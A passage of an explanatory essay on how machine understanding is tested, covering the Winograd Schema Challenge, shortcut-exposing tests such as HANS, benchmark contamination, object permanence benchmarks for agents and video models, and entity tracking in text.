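The trophy and tree examples come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque designed to prevent such tricks. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque named the challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators.

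Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, offered these pairs as an alternative to the Turing test. They disliked that a machine has to pretend to be a person to pass Turing's test, for example by inventing a height and a family. They also noted that programs in Turing-style competitions relied on jokes and evasions. A question about a pronoun has a definite answer, and no expert has to judge the reply.

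A method that ignores the word that changes can't get both sentences in a pair right. A program that always chooses the first noun, for instance, will get one right and the other wrong. If the tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, the program will score about 50%, the same as guessing.

The designers also excluded pairs that a solver could answer from the vocabulary alone. They rejected one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. They rejected another about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since racecars and speed often appear together in text, and suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that a huge collection of text would not help much. For Winograd's own example, they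 thought it wildly implausible that statistics about the words "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer. The solver would have to know something about councils and demonstrators.

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve the challenge.

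*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs' scores on the challenge rose. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. In May 2019 a team including Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. By November another team had reached 90.1%, while people score about 95%. The successful programs were language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further on pronoun questions. The November team had paid online workers to write about 44,000 of these questions.

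Some of this success came from shortcuts that the designers had missed. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences, including the one about the tree. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested the language model RoBERTa on sentences with essential parts missing. Without its two nouns, the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and a person could only guess which noun "it" refers to. RoBERTa still chose the right noun for 61% of such fragments, and for 65% when it saw only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun. It scored 89.7% on the full sentences, but only 79.4% when it had to get both sentences of a pair right to earn credit.

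These shortcuts explain only part of the score. A model that guessed would get both sentences right 25% of the time, so 79.4% is still high. RoBERTa also scored 89.5% without the 37 suspect sentences, almost the same as on the full test. The extra training raises a more serious doubt. When Elazar and colleagues tested models without it and required both sentences to be right, the models did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on thousands of similar questions, which makes approximate retrieval a plausible explanation. GPT-3 did well with few or no practice questions, but its result is also hard to interpret because its training data included some of the test.

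Kocijan, Davis and their colleagues, who included two of the test's original designers, concluded that it had failed as a measure of common sense. People seem to use what they know about containers to decide what "it" means, and the designers had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. They later saw this as a mistake, because a machine may reach the same answer by another method. They also thought the test's questions were too narrow, since they hardly touched on crafts, farming or what one person knows about another's beliefs. They had considered asking for explanations as well as answers, but had no clear way to grade them. Their conclusion concerned the models of 2022. Scores were already so close to those of people that the test can reveal little about later models.

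### Items on which a shortcut fails

A tester who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference (NLI), the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models were outputting "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first, and tested this with a set of items called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

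HANS tests for three versions of this shortcut. In the loosest, a model treats a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor". In the second, the sentence is taken to imply any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". In the third, it is taken to imply any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 items for each version, and the shortcut gave the right answer on half of them.

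Four models took the HANS test, including Google's BERT, which had scored 84.1% on MNLI, the standard test of the time. The models almost always answered "yes", so their scores were nearly perfect on items where the shortcut worked and mostly below 10% on items where it failed. BERT got every item wrong in which the two people swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Models that merely lacked the ability would have guessed and scored near 50%, so scores near zero are strong evidence that these models were following the shortcut.

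People also found HANS hard. Online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they were probably not using the shortcut. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The models had learned the shortcut from their training data. In MNLI, 2,158 training items fitted the loosest version of the shortcut and 261 went against it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items in the style of HANS to the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS. They could have learned to attend to sentence structure, or they could have learned the templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training and tested BERT on those. BERT did well on some of them and got 0% on others, so it had probably learned something about sentence structure as well as some of the templates.

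The shortcut weakened in later models but did not disappear at once. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several chatbots on HANS items. On items where the shortcut misleads, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 100% for reused words, 73.5% for unbroken runs and 80% for complete clauses. Meta's smaller LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 6% on unbroken runs where the shortcut misleads and 99.7% on those where it helps, much as BERT had. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its score on misleading clauses to 94% but lowered it on misleading runs to 61.3%.

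A newer paper, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), tests for a different shortcut, which is to answer by plausibility and ignore the grammar. On hard questions about complex but plausible sentences, Anthropic's Claude answered only 18% correctly without step-by-step reasoning and 58.8% with it. For implausible sentences, the figures were 15.6% and 60.8%. On easy questions about equally complex sentences, reasoning added 48.9 points when the sentence was implausible but only 13.7 when it was plausible. Claude had probably been relying on plausibility for the easy questions. It also did badly on the hard questions about plausible sentences, so the shortcut can't have been its only difficulty.

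### How much of a score is memory?

Contamination is harder to expose this way, because a memorised answer is correct. The most direct evidence comes from people who can search the training data. For example, Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for three such signs in MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They studied six models, which they call frontier models although all dated from 2024 or the first half of 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

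In their first experiment, they searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% were contaminated, including six of the nine philosophy questions. The contaminated questions are easy to find online, but this doesn't show that any of the models trained on them.

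They also estimated that contamination had raised scores in science and mathematics by 5.4 percentage points. They calculated this figure by multiplying the reported accuracy (0.74) by the contamination rate (0.181) and a fixed 0.4, instead of measuring the gain, so the formula would produce a gain even if the models had memorised nothing. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, measured the gain for five tests of natural language inference, including HANS. They trained two models, searched the training data for overlaps, and compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean part. They found practically no inflation, even on tests where large parts of the items overlapped with the training data. An overlap is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that a score is too high.

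In the second experiment, Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. When the new versions described things indirectly instead of naming them, the average score fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. They argue that a model that was only reasoning would show no drop. But indirect descriptions make a question harder for anyone, because the reader must first work out what they refer to. GPT-4o's own score did not fall, possibly because it wrote the new versions. The paper's figures are also inconsistent: the average drop is 7 points when calculated by model and 11.5 when calculated by subject. The largest drops, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics, although the web search had found the most contamination in science and mathematics.

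In the third experiment, the models had to fill in either a word missing from a question or a missing wrong answer. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if a model supplied the exact word or at least half of the wrong answer, which happened for 72.5% of the questions on average. They compared these results with random guessing, which is too low a standard because language models learn by predicting words from their context and can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen. Wrong answers can be predictable too. If three options are 2, 4 and 8, the fourth may well be 16. Exact matches for whole wrong answers, which averaged 14.2%, are better evidence of memory.

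DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a word or a wrong answer exactly, but it supplied at least half of the wrong answer 76.6% of the time, more than any other model. It answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. Reddy and Karmakar propose that it stored the ideas in the questions without the wording. A scoring fault could produce the same results. If the model wrote out long reasoning and the program compared all of it with the missing text, partial matches would be common and exact ones very rare.

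The three experiments give good reason to distrust small differences between MMLU scores, but they don't show how much of any model's score came from memory.

### How far could a table go?

A tester who generates new items at random doesn't need to know what a model has seen. This works only if there are too many possible items for the model to have stored all the answers. Philosophers had already debated the case of a machine that stores every answer.

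In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, all written down in advance by programmers. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and types the next line from it. It is the conversational equivalent of LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

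Block knew that nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up stored conversations. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be conceivable. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber based an argument on the size of the table it would need. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a table for a long enough conversation could not fit in the universe. If English carries about one bit of information per character, a common estimate, the number of sensible texts doubles with each character. At about 270 characters, or three or four lines of print, there are more of them than atoms in the observable universe. Shieber accepted that Block's machine was conceivable, but argued that a real machine that passes a long test must be doing something other than looking up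 stored conversations.

The same reasoning applies to a shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then repeatedly swaps two of them. Each swap can involve any of three pairs, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of 20 swaps and 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, sequences of 50. If the ball always starts under the same cup, a table can record where it ends up using two bits per sequence. A table for 20 swaps would take up less than a gigabyte and fit on a phone, but a table for 50 would fill about 180 billion one-terabyte drives, more than 20 for every person alive.

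Memorising games would be little help to a model, even if each game had only 20 swaps. If the model had memorised a million of them, the chance that a new random game matched one would be about 1 in 3,500. Copying the answer from a game that differed in a single swap would give the wrong answer every time. Wherever the ball is, two of the three possible swaps move it to different cups and the third leaves it where it is, so replacing any one swap with another always changes the final answer. A solver that missed one random swap and followed all the others would be right only a third of the time, the same as guessing.

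But a simple rule solves every game, however long. The solver remembers which cup has the ball, and when a swap involves that cup, it switches its record to the other cup in the swap. Written as a table, the rule has nine entries, one for each combination of three positions and three swaps, and the solver reuses it at every step. For example, a ball in the middle goes left when the left and middle cups change places, goes right when the middle and right cups do, and stays where it is when the left and right cups do.

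A large set of random items can therefore rule out memorised answers, but not a narrow procedure. Shieber's argument is stronger for conversation because a judge can raise any subject, so whatever replaces the lookup table has to handle all of them. In the shell game, a rule with nine entries is enough. A perfect score on many random 50-swap games would be excellent evidence that a solver keeps track of a position, and on an ability-based account it might count as understanding the swaps. It would not show that the solver knows there is a ball. If someone pocketed the ball mid-game, the rule would still return the position of a cup. Including such a game in the test could reveal this limitation, which more ordinary games would not.

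## How is object permanence tested in machines?

Most tests of object permanence in machines adapt one of the two main methods that psychologists developed for babies, who can't answer questions.

### Searching and looking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget let an infant see a toy, covered it with a cloth and watched what the infant did. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1954), he reports that infants under about eight months did not lift the cloth, even if they had been reaching for the toy a moment earlier. He concluded that the hidden toy no longer existed for them. Slightly older infants searched, but if they had found the toy several times in one place and then watched Piaget hide it in another, they went back to the first place. Children were around 18 months old before they could reliably find a toy that he had moved while it was hidden in his hand.

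Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, measured how long infants looked at an event instead of whether they searched. Their method, called violation of expectation, relies on babies' tendency to look longer at things they did not expect. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen it many times and a liking for novelty would have made them look longer at the shortened one. They did not show this preference when the box stood beside the screen, out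 of its way.

Later experiments found object permanence in even younger infants. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, give 3.5 months as the earliest age at which infants represent hidden objects.

The two methods give different ages mainly because searching also requires the infant to want the toy, remember where it is, and plan to remove the cloth before grasping it. Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts found in 1986 that five-month-olds would reach in the dark for an object they had seen before the lights went out. They had no cloth to remove, which suggests that planning is a large part of the difficulty. Search tasks can also fail to show what older children know. Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada (2000) found that two-year-olds who had to predict where a falling object would end up showed no knowledge that solid surfaces stop it, although much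 younger infants seem to expect this in experiments that measure looking.

A looking-time test can seem to show object permanence in an infant who lacks it. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants in the drawbridge experiment may simply have preferred to watch the longer movement. Search tests can make the opposite error, missing object permanence in an infant who has it, and tests for machines have both problems.

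### A battery for agents that search

In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues introduced O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), a set of search tasks for artificial agents. It runs in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where researchers test programs on tasks from animal and infant psychology. The agent sees the arena from its own position and must move to a reward. The full battery has more than 13,000 items that require object permanence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* describes a study that used 2,188 items, including three kinds of object permanence test.

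In the cup tests, adapted from a set of tests for primates, the reward drops out of sight behind one of three barriers. The agent has to cross a ramp to reach it and can't come back, so it gets only one choice. In the grid tests, the reward disappears into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. The third kind of test comes from experiments with day-old chicks. The reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward is then deflected to one side and rolls behind a barrier. When the lights come back on, it could be in only one place.

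A psychologist who tests a chick can assume that it wants food and can walk, but researchers can't assume this of an artificial agent. The battery therefore also contains control items in which the barriers are transparent or the holes too shallow to hide anything. Other items test only whether the agent can reach a visible reward, use ramps and avoid lava. Both kinds of item are needed because a single result has several explanations. An agent with object permanence may fail because it runs out of time on the way to the reward, and an agent without it may succeed because going forward and turning left often earned a reward in training.

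### From item features to abilities

To choose among these explanations, the researchers use a measurement layout, a diagram of how an item's features and an agent's abilities combine to produce success or failure. They build it in three steps.

First, they describe each item by features anyone can check, such as how far away the reward is, how long it stays hidden, how many hiding places there are and whether there is a ramp.

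Next, they list what might affect an agent's results. For this battery, they assumed seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. They added a bias towards the left or right and a noise level for unexplained successes and failures. These nine values make up the agent's cognitive profile.

The third step is to write a formula, called a linking function, for each connection. The formula for ramps is 1 − (1 − a) × b, where a is the agent's ability with ramps, from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if the item has a ramp and 0 if it doesn't. Without a ramp the result is 1, whatever the agent's ability. The formula for memory is σ(m − t), where m is how long the agent's memory lasts in seconds, t is how many seconds the reward stays hidden, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An agent whose memory lasts as long as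 the reward stays hidden gets 0.5, and one with a much longer memory gets almost 1. For object permanence, the demand grows with the number of hiding places, and the researchers multiply the result by the memory score because an agent that forgets the reward can't look for it.

They then multiply the scores for object permanence, movement and vision to get the chance of success, and adjust it for noise. Multiplying means a strength in one ability can't make up for a lack of another, so an agent with excellent vision will still fail if it can't get over a ramp in its way.

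The formulas predict an agent's results from its profile. The researchers use Bayes' rule to work in the other direction, inferring the profile from the results. They start with no strong assumptions about the abilities, then give more weight to profiles that make the agent's actual successes and failures more likely. There are too many possible profiles to check them all, so a sampling program draws 2,000 of the more plausible ones. For each ability, the average across these profiles is the estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is.

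### An agent that can't use ramps

One agent in the study has object permanence but fails at ramps. It passes 95% of items without a ramp and 10% of items with one. A simplified calculation shows how a tester could discover this.

Suppose that only two abilities matter, object permanence and ramps, and that each is either good (0.95) or poor (0.1). All four combinations are equally likely at the start. The agent takes three items in turn.

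| Result so far | Chance that object permanence is good | Chance that ramp ability is good |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50% | 50% |
| Fails with a hidden reward and a ramp | 35% | 35% |
| Then fails with a visible reward and a ramp | 47% | 3% |
| Then succeeds with a hidden reward and no ramp | 89% | 1% |

The first failure counts equally against both abilities. An agent good at both would fail this item about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), while an agent good at only one would fail about 90% of the time, whichever it was. The second failure can't be due to poor object permanence, because the reward was in plain view. It makes poor ramp ability very likely, which also explains the first failure, so the estimate for object permanence goes back up despite the second failure. The third result is the first direct evidence that the agent can find hidden things.

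An evaluator who only counted correct answers would record one out of three. An agent that was excellent at ramps but could not tell where hidden rewards were could get the same score.

### Thirty simulated agents

To test the method, the researchers needed agents whose abilities they already knew, so they split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results from chosen probabilities. Team B saw only the results and had to work out what each agent was like.

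Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It identified all five reference agents, such as one that passed every item and one that passed half of them at random. It also identified most of the agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as trouble with lava or poor eyesight. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates of object permanence had a root mean square error of 0.28 for all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 that Team A had built using only features in the layout.

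The layouts also predicted results on items that Team B had set aside. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a simpler method, which predicts the agent's average success rate for every item. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The layouts scored better for 21 agents, the same for four and worse for five. For the agent that couldn't use ramps, the layouts scored 0.060 and the simpler method scored 0.240.

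The method failed when the layout left out something important. One agent could find hidden rewards only in cup tests. The layout didn't include the type of test, so Team B wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms.

It also missed both "fraudsters", agents without object permanence that always go to the place where they last saw the reward. This strategy works on everything except some of the chick tests, in which the reward changes direction in the dark. The study had 359 cup tests that required object permanence and only 36 such chick tests, so the fraudsters' few failures carried little weight. This is a serious weakness in an understanding test, because the fraudsters were the agents it most needed to catch. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the chick tests when an agent does well on everything else.

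The 30 agents were lists of simulated results, and no trained program took the tests. The study shows that measurement layouts can recover abilities when the results arise roughly as the formulas describe, but a trained agent might fail for reasons that the diagram leaves out.

### Surprise in video models

Luca Weihs and colleagues adapted the looking method for their Infant-Level Physical Reasoning Benchmark, or InfLevel, published in 2022. They showed video models possible and impossible events to test whether the models were sensitive to three principles known from infant research: objects move along continuous paths, solid objects don't pass through each other, and unsupported objects fall. The ten types of model they tested performed at or near chance on all three.

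Newer models do much better on a comparable test, IntPhys, which also pairs possible and impossible videos. Testers use a model's prediction error as a measure of surprise and check whether the error is higher for the impossible video. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a score of 84.2% for the second-largest version of V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that learns by predicting missing parts of videos.

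They doubted that such scores show object permanence, and tested what V-JEPA 2 predicted for a hidden part of a scene. They made pairs of simple animated scenes that were identical except inside a hidden strip, where a moving ball either continued or vanished, and checked which scene the model's prediction for the strip resembled more. At the moment the ball went out of sight, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. About a quarter of a second later, this fell to 0%, although a faint trace of the ball remained in the prediction. The model kept a stationary ball in 41% of scenes on average. The result also depended on how much of the surrounding video was visible. When most of it was hidden too, the model kept the moving ball for about 1.1 seconds.

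A model can therefore do well on a test of surprise while its predictions quickly lose track of a hidden ball. This supports the kind of doubt Rivera and colleagues raised about infants. Xie and Alanwar used plain rendered scenes, so their result may not hold for every kind of video.

### The shell game on video

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) examined an existing set of videos of the shell game played with real cups. They found that many contained cues that gave away the answer, such as a transparent cup or one that looked different from the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set. On the 65 videos with three cups, at least one swap and no such cues, it scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

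They then built VET-Bench (Visual Entity Tracking Benchmark), which has 50 cup games and 50 card games where the player has to find the queen. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and shows three identical objects being swapped five times. No single frame reveals the answer or a swap. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second has enough information to follow it. Liu and Lee describe the task as easy for people but give no human score.

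All of the existing models tested scored near chance. With 50 videos, a guesser will usually score between about 20% and 46%, so the differences among these models mean little. The models did no better than guessing even with two cups, where a player only has to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

When no cups were swapped, most of the models were almost perfect. A model can do this by repeating the position it saw in the opening frames, without representing a hidden ball, so the result doesn't show that the models had object permanence and only lacked the ability to follow movement. VET-Bench mostly tests tracking, and a model that fails it may still represent the ball as being under a cup but have lost track of which one.

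By October 2026 the best models had solved the benchmark. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, collected these results, which include 107 real cup games from which Liu and Lee had removed videos with visual giveaways:

| System | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 38% | 36% |
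| Molmo2, trained to write out paths | 92% | 90% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a separate tracking program | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 also scored 91% when Yang and colleagues mirrored the real videos from left to right, so it had probably not memorised the answers. Models with public weights remained near chance unless they had help.

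The row for Qwen3-VL-32B with a tracking program shows why testers have to specify which system they are testing. A separate program follows every cup, and the language model only has to say which cup the ball was under just after it was hidden. Together they answer every VET-Bench question correctly, but the language model can't do so alone. When Yang and colleagues gave it both the tracker's report and the shuffled video, its score on the cup game fell from 100% to 76%, because it sometimes followed its own mistaken reading of the video.

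### Writing out the path

Liu and Lee found that a model near chance on VET-Bench can score above 90% if it first writes out where the object went. They showed this with one model, Molmo2, whose developers had already trained it extensively to follow objects in video. When asked directly where the queen of hearts ended up, Molmo2 answered "left" or "right" without using that skill.

Liu and Lee trained the model further on 300 short texts, with no videos. Each text contained an invented path, written as a list of times and coordinates, followed by the correct answer. The training took three minutes on one processor. The model then wrote a path for each real test video, with a position every half-second, and based its answer on the last position. In one example, the queen ends at 750 on a horizontal scale from 0 to 1,000, so the answer is "right". The model's accuracy rose to 91%.

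The result shows that Molmo2 could already follow the card but did not use this skill to answer direct questions until it was trained to do so. Its earlier failure was therefore not due to poor perception.

Writing down the swaps was not enough for Gemini 3 Pro. It listed them one by one and reasoned correctly from its list, but the list often named the wrong cups or included swaps that never happened. Molmo2's results don't show that it understands hidden objects in general. Once it has written the path, it only has to turn a number into a word, which doesn't require any idea of a ball. The trained model also fell back to chance on real cup games.

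Liu and Lee offer a theoretical reason why intermediate steps help. They proved that tracking five or more identical objects is an NC¹-complete problem. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true, transformers (the usual design for language models) with a fixed number of layers can't solve such problems for videos of every length if they answer without intermediate steps. Writing down each position gives the model another step of computation. The proof doesn't cover games with three cups.

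Models with a different design can track an object without writing out its path. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes models that carry information forward from one step to the next and answer directly. It reports that, partway through training, accuracy jumped on games of 50 swaps, although the training games had at most 30. The absence of a written path therefore isn't evidence that a model has lost the object. The form of the input also matters, since *MET-Bench* found a large gap between how well models track objects described in text and objects shown in images.

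### Pictures and quantities

Two other tests from 2026 examine abilities close to object permanence. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions about still images, designed to rely as little as possible on language or knowledge. Some involve finding the odd shape out, and others involve following one line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On questions about which points a line connects, people scored 89.5% and Gemini scored 13.2%.

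These pictures don't test object permanence, because nothing in them disappears from view. But a model that confuses two lines where they cross will probably also confuse two identical cups that pass each other. Chen, Xie and colleagues also let image generators answer by drawing on the picture, since a child given a maze would trace the route rather than describe it. They report promising but unreliable gains, especially in tracking. As with infants, the type of response a test requires can affect the score.

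*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted another of Piaget's tests, conservation. A child who understands conservation knows that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change how much there is. The benchmark has 192 videos in which something changes appearance but its number, length, volume or size stays the same. Each is paired with a video of the same objects in which the quantity does change. People averaged 98% on a sample of the questions, but only six took part. The 112 models scored between about 20% and 69%, and guessing would be expected to score 33%.

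Many of the correct answers came from models usually answering "the same" whether or not the quantity had changed. Without the paired videos, this habit would have looked like some understanding of conservation. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. A model that guessed would get both videos in a pair right about 11% of the time, and 82 of the models scored below 10%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the videos with blank images, the models they retested still answered "the same" most of the time.

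That paper's title is too broad to apply to models in general. The three best models, all from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got both videos right in more than a third of the pairs. The models tested on this benchmark and *Baby Vision* were about the same age as those that failed VET-Bench. Scores on VET-Bench rose from chance to 100% within months, so neither result reliably shows how the newest models would perform.

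### Can developers train it in?

Developers can try to teach object permanence to a model that lacks it. Zhang and colleagues designed 150 types of animated scene, 90 about object permanence and 60 about solidity, and made 10,000 versions of each by changing details such as colours and lighting. In one type, a ball is under the front cup of three on a turntable, and after the turntable makes half a turn, the cup with the ball is at the back. They used an earlier set of these animations to train PWM-WROP, a model that generates video.

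They then tested 14 video models on 300 clips. Each model received the first half of a clip and a description, and generated the rest. Twenty people compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them. PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four models that directly continue a video. Its version of the turntable clip showed the cup at the back being lifted, while the version from ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 showed the cup at the front being lifted, with a ball under it.

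This is weak evidence that the training taught object permanence. The exam used the same 150 types of scene as the training, so PWM-WROP, unlike the other models, had been trained on every type of problem in it. The people who compared the videos also considered how natural the motion looked and how well it fitted the description. The 14 models did not include the original model from before it was trained on these scenes. Zhang and colleagues say they can't attribute the lead to training alone, because the models also differ in design.

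Xie and Alanwar used better controls. They trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on animations of a ball entering a box that later opens. Before training, the model predicted the ball in the opened box in 5% of scenes, and afterwards in 100%. It did not predict a ball in a box that had never contained one. Its IntPhys score also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on animations without containers raised the score too, so a higher score did not show that a model had learned that objects stay in boxes.

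Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson. In another experiment, the researchers hid parts of ordinary videos and trained the model to predict them. The model then kept predicting a hidden moving ball for longer, but after about a second it mostly predicted that the ball was where it had disappeared, as if hidden objects stopped moving. A test that hid only stationary objects would not have revealed this error.

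A skill learned through training can still count as understanding. Piaget thought that infants learn object permanence through experience, and nobody denies that adults have it just because they learned it. On an ability-based view, understanding depends on how far the skill extends. If a model has trained on 10,000 turntable scenes, success on another one shows little. A developer could instead train a model on tunnels and screens, leave out every scene with a container, and then test it on boxes and cups. Success there would be much better evidence, because a model that had only learned what happens with tunnels and screens would have no container scenes to copy.

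By this standard, Molmo2's skill with written paths is narrow, since it didn't carry over from animated cups to real ones. Xie and Alanwar got a more encouraging result by training V-JEPA 2 on videos of real hands closing and opening. In clips it had not seen, including some of two new people, the trained model distinguished a coin still in the hand from one removed just before the hand closed. A model that always or never predicted a coin would have failed this test.

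GPT-6.1 has passed the widest range of shell games, but OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, and mirroring the videos can't rule that out. VET-Bench has no game in which someone removes the ball, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model understands that a cup can be empty.

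## Can a test in words show that a model represents a world?

To understand a story, a reader has to keep track of where objects are and how they change, even when the text doesn't say. Researchers call this entity tracking. It is the textual counterpart of object permanence, the understanding that an object in a video still exists when something covers it. Suppose Dora puts a key in a box, closes the lid and carries the box to the kitchen. The story doesn't say where the key is now, but a reader who understands it knows that the key is in the kitchen. If Dora then takes the key out, and nothing else was in the box, the reader also knows that the box is empty.

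The parallel is not exact, because an infant can't see the toy under the cloth, whereas a language model can refer back to every earlier sentence that fits in its input. A test in words therefore relies less on memory, but it can test whether a model infers a situation that no sentence describes.

### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built an influential test of this kind. A short item in the same style might have three boxes and three moves:

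| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting contents | book | apple, key | bell |
| Move the key from Box 2 to Box 1 | book, key | apple | bell |
| Move the book from Box 1 to Box 3 | key | apple | bell, book |
| Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 1 | key, apple | empty | bell, book |

The model reads the starting contents and the moves, but not the later states, and has to complete the sentence "Box 1 contains". The right answer is the key and the apple. A model that repeats the starting contents will output "the book". One that lists everything mentioned with Box 1 will include all three objects, and one that uses only the last move will leave out the key.

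The real items have seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and up to 12 operations, some of which put new objects in or take objects out. Kim and Schuster ask about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

They designed their test strictly because an earlier one had been easy to pass without any tracking. In that test, Belinda Li and colleagues described liquids being poured between seven beakers, then trained a classifier to read the beakers' contents from a language model's internal activity. The classifier was correct about three-quarters of the time. But 62.7% of the questions were about beakers whose contents hadn't changed since the start, and another 24.9% were about beakers that had become empty, which a word like "drain" indicates. On the remaining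 12.4%, the classifier was correct 3.1% of the time.

Kim and Schuster therefore left out any instruction to empty a box. They used objects that could plausibly be in any of the boxes, because a model may have learned from recipes that eggs end up in bowls. In one version, the worked examples shown to the model described containers and moves in different words from the test items, so copying the phrasing would not help. They also gave the test items different starting patterns from the examples. If an example began with two objects in the first box and one in each of the others, no test item did, so a model could not reuse an example's answer with new nouns.

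In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents. GPT-3.5, whose training included a lot of program code, was right more than a quarter of the time even about boxes changed by seven operations. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the examples used different words. It had more trouble with instructions to move the "contents" of a box without naming them, and after several operations it did little better than guessing.

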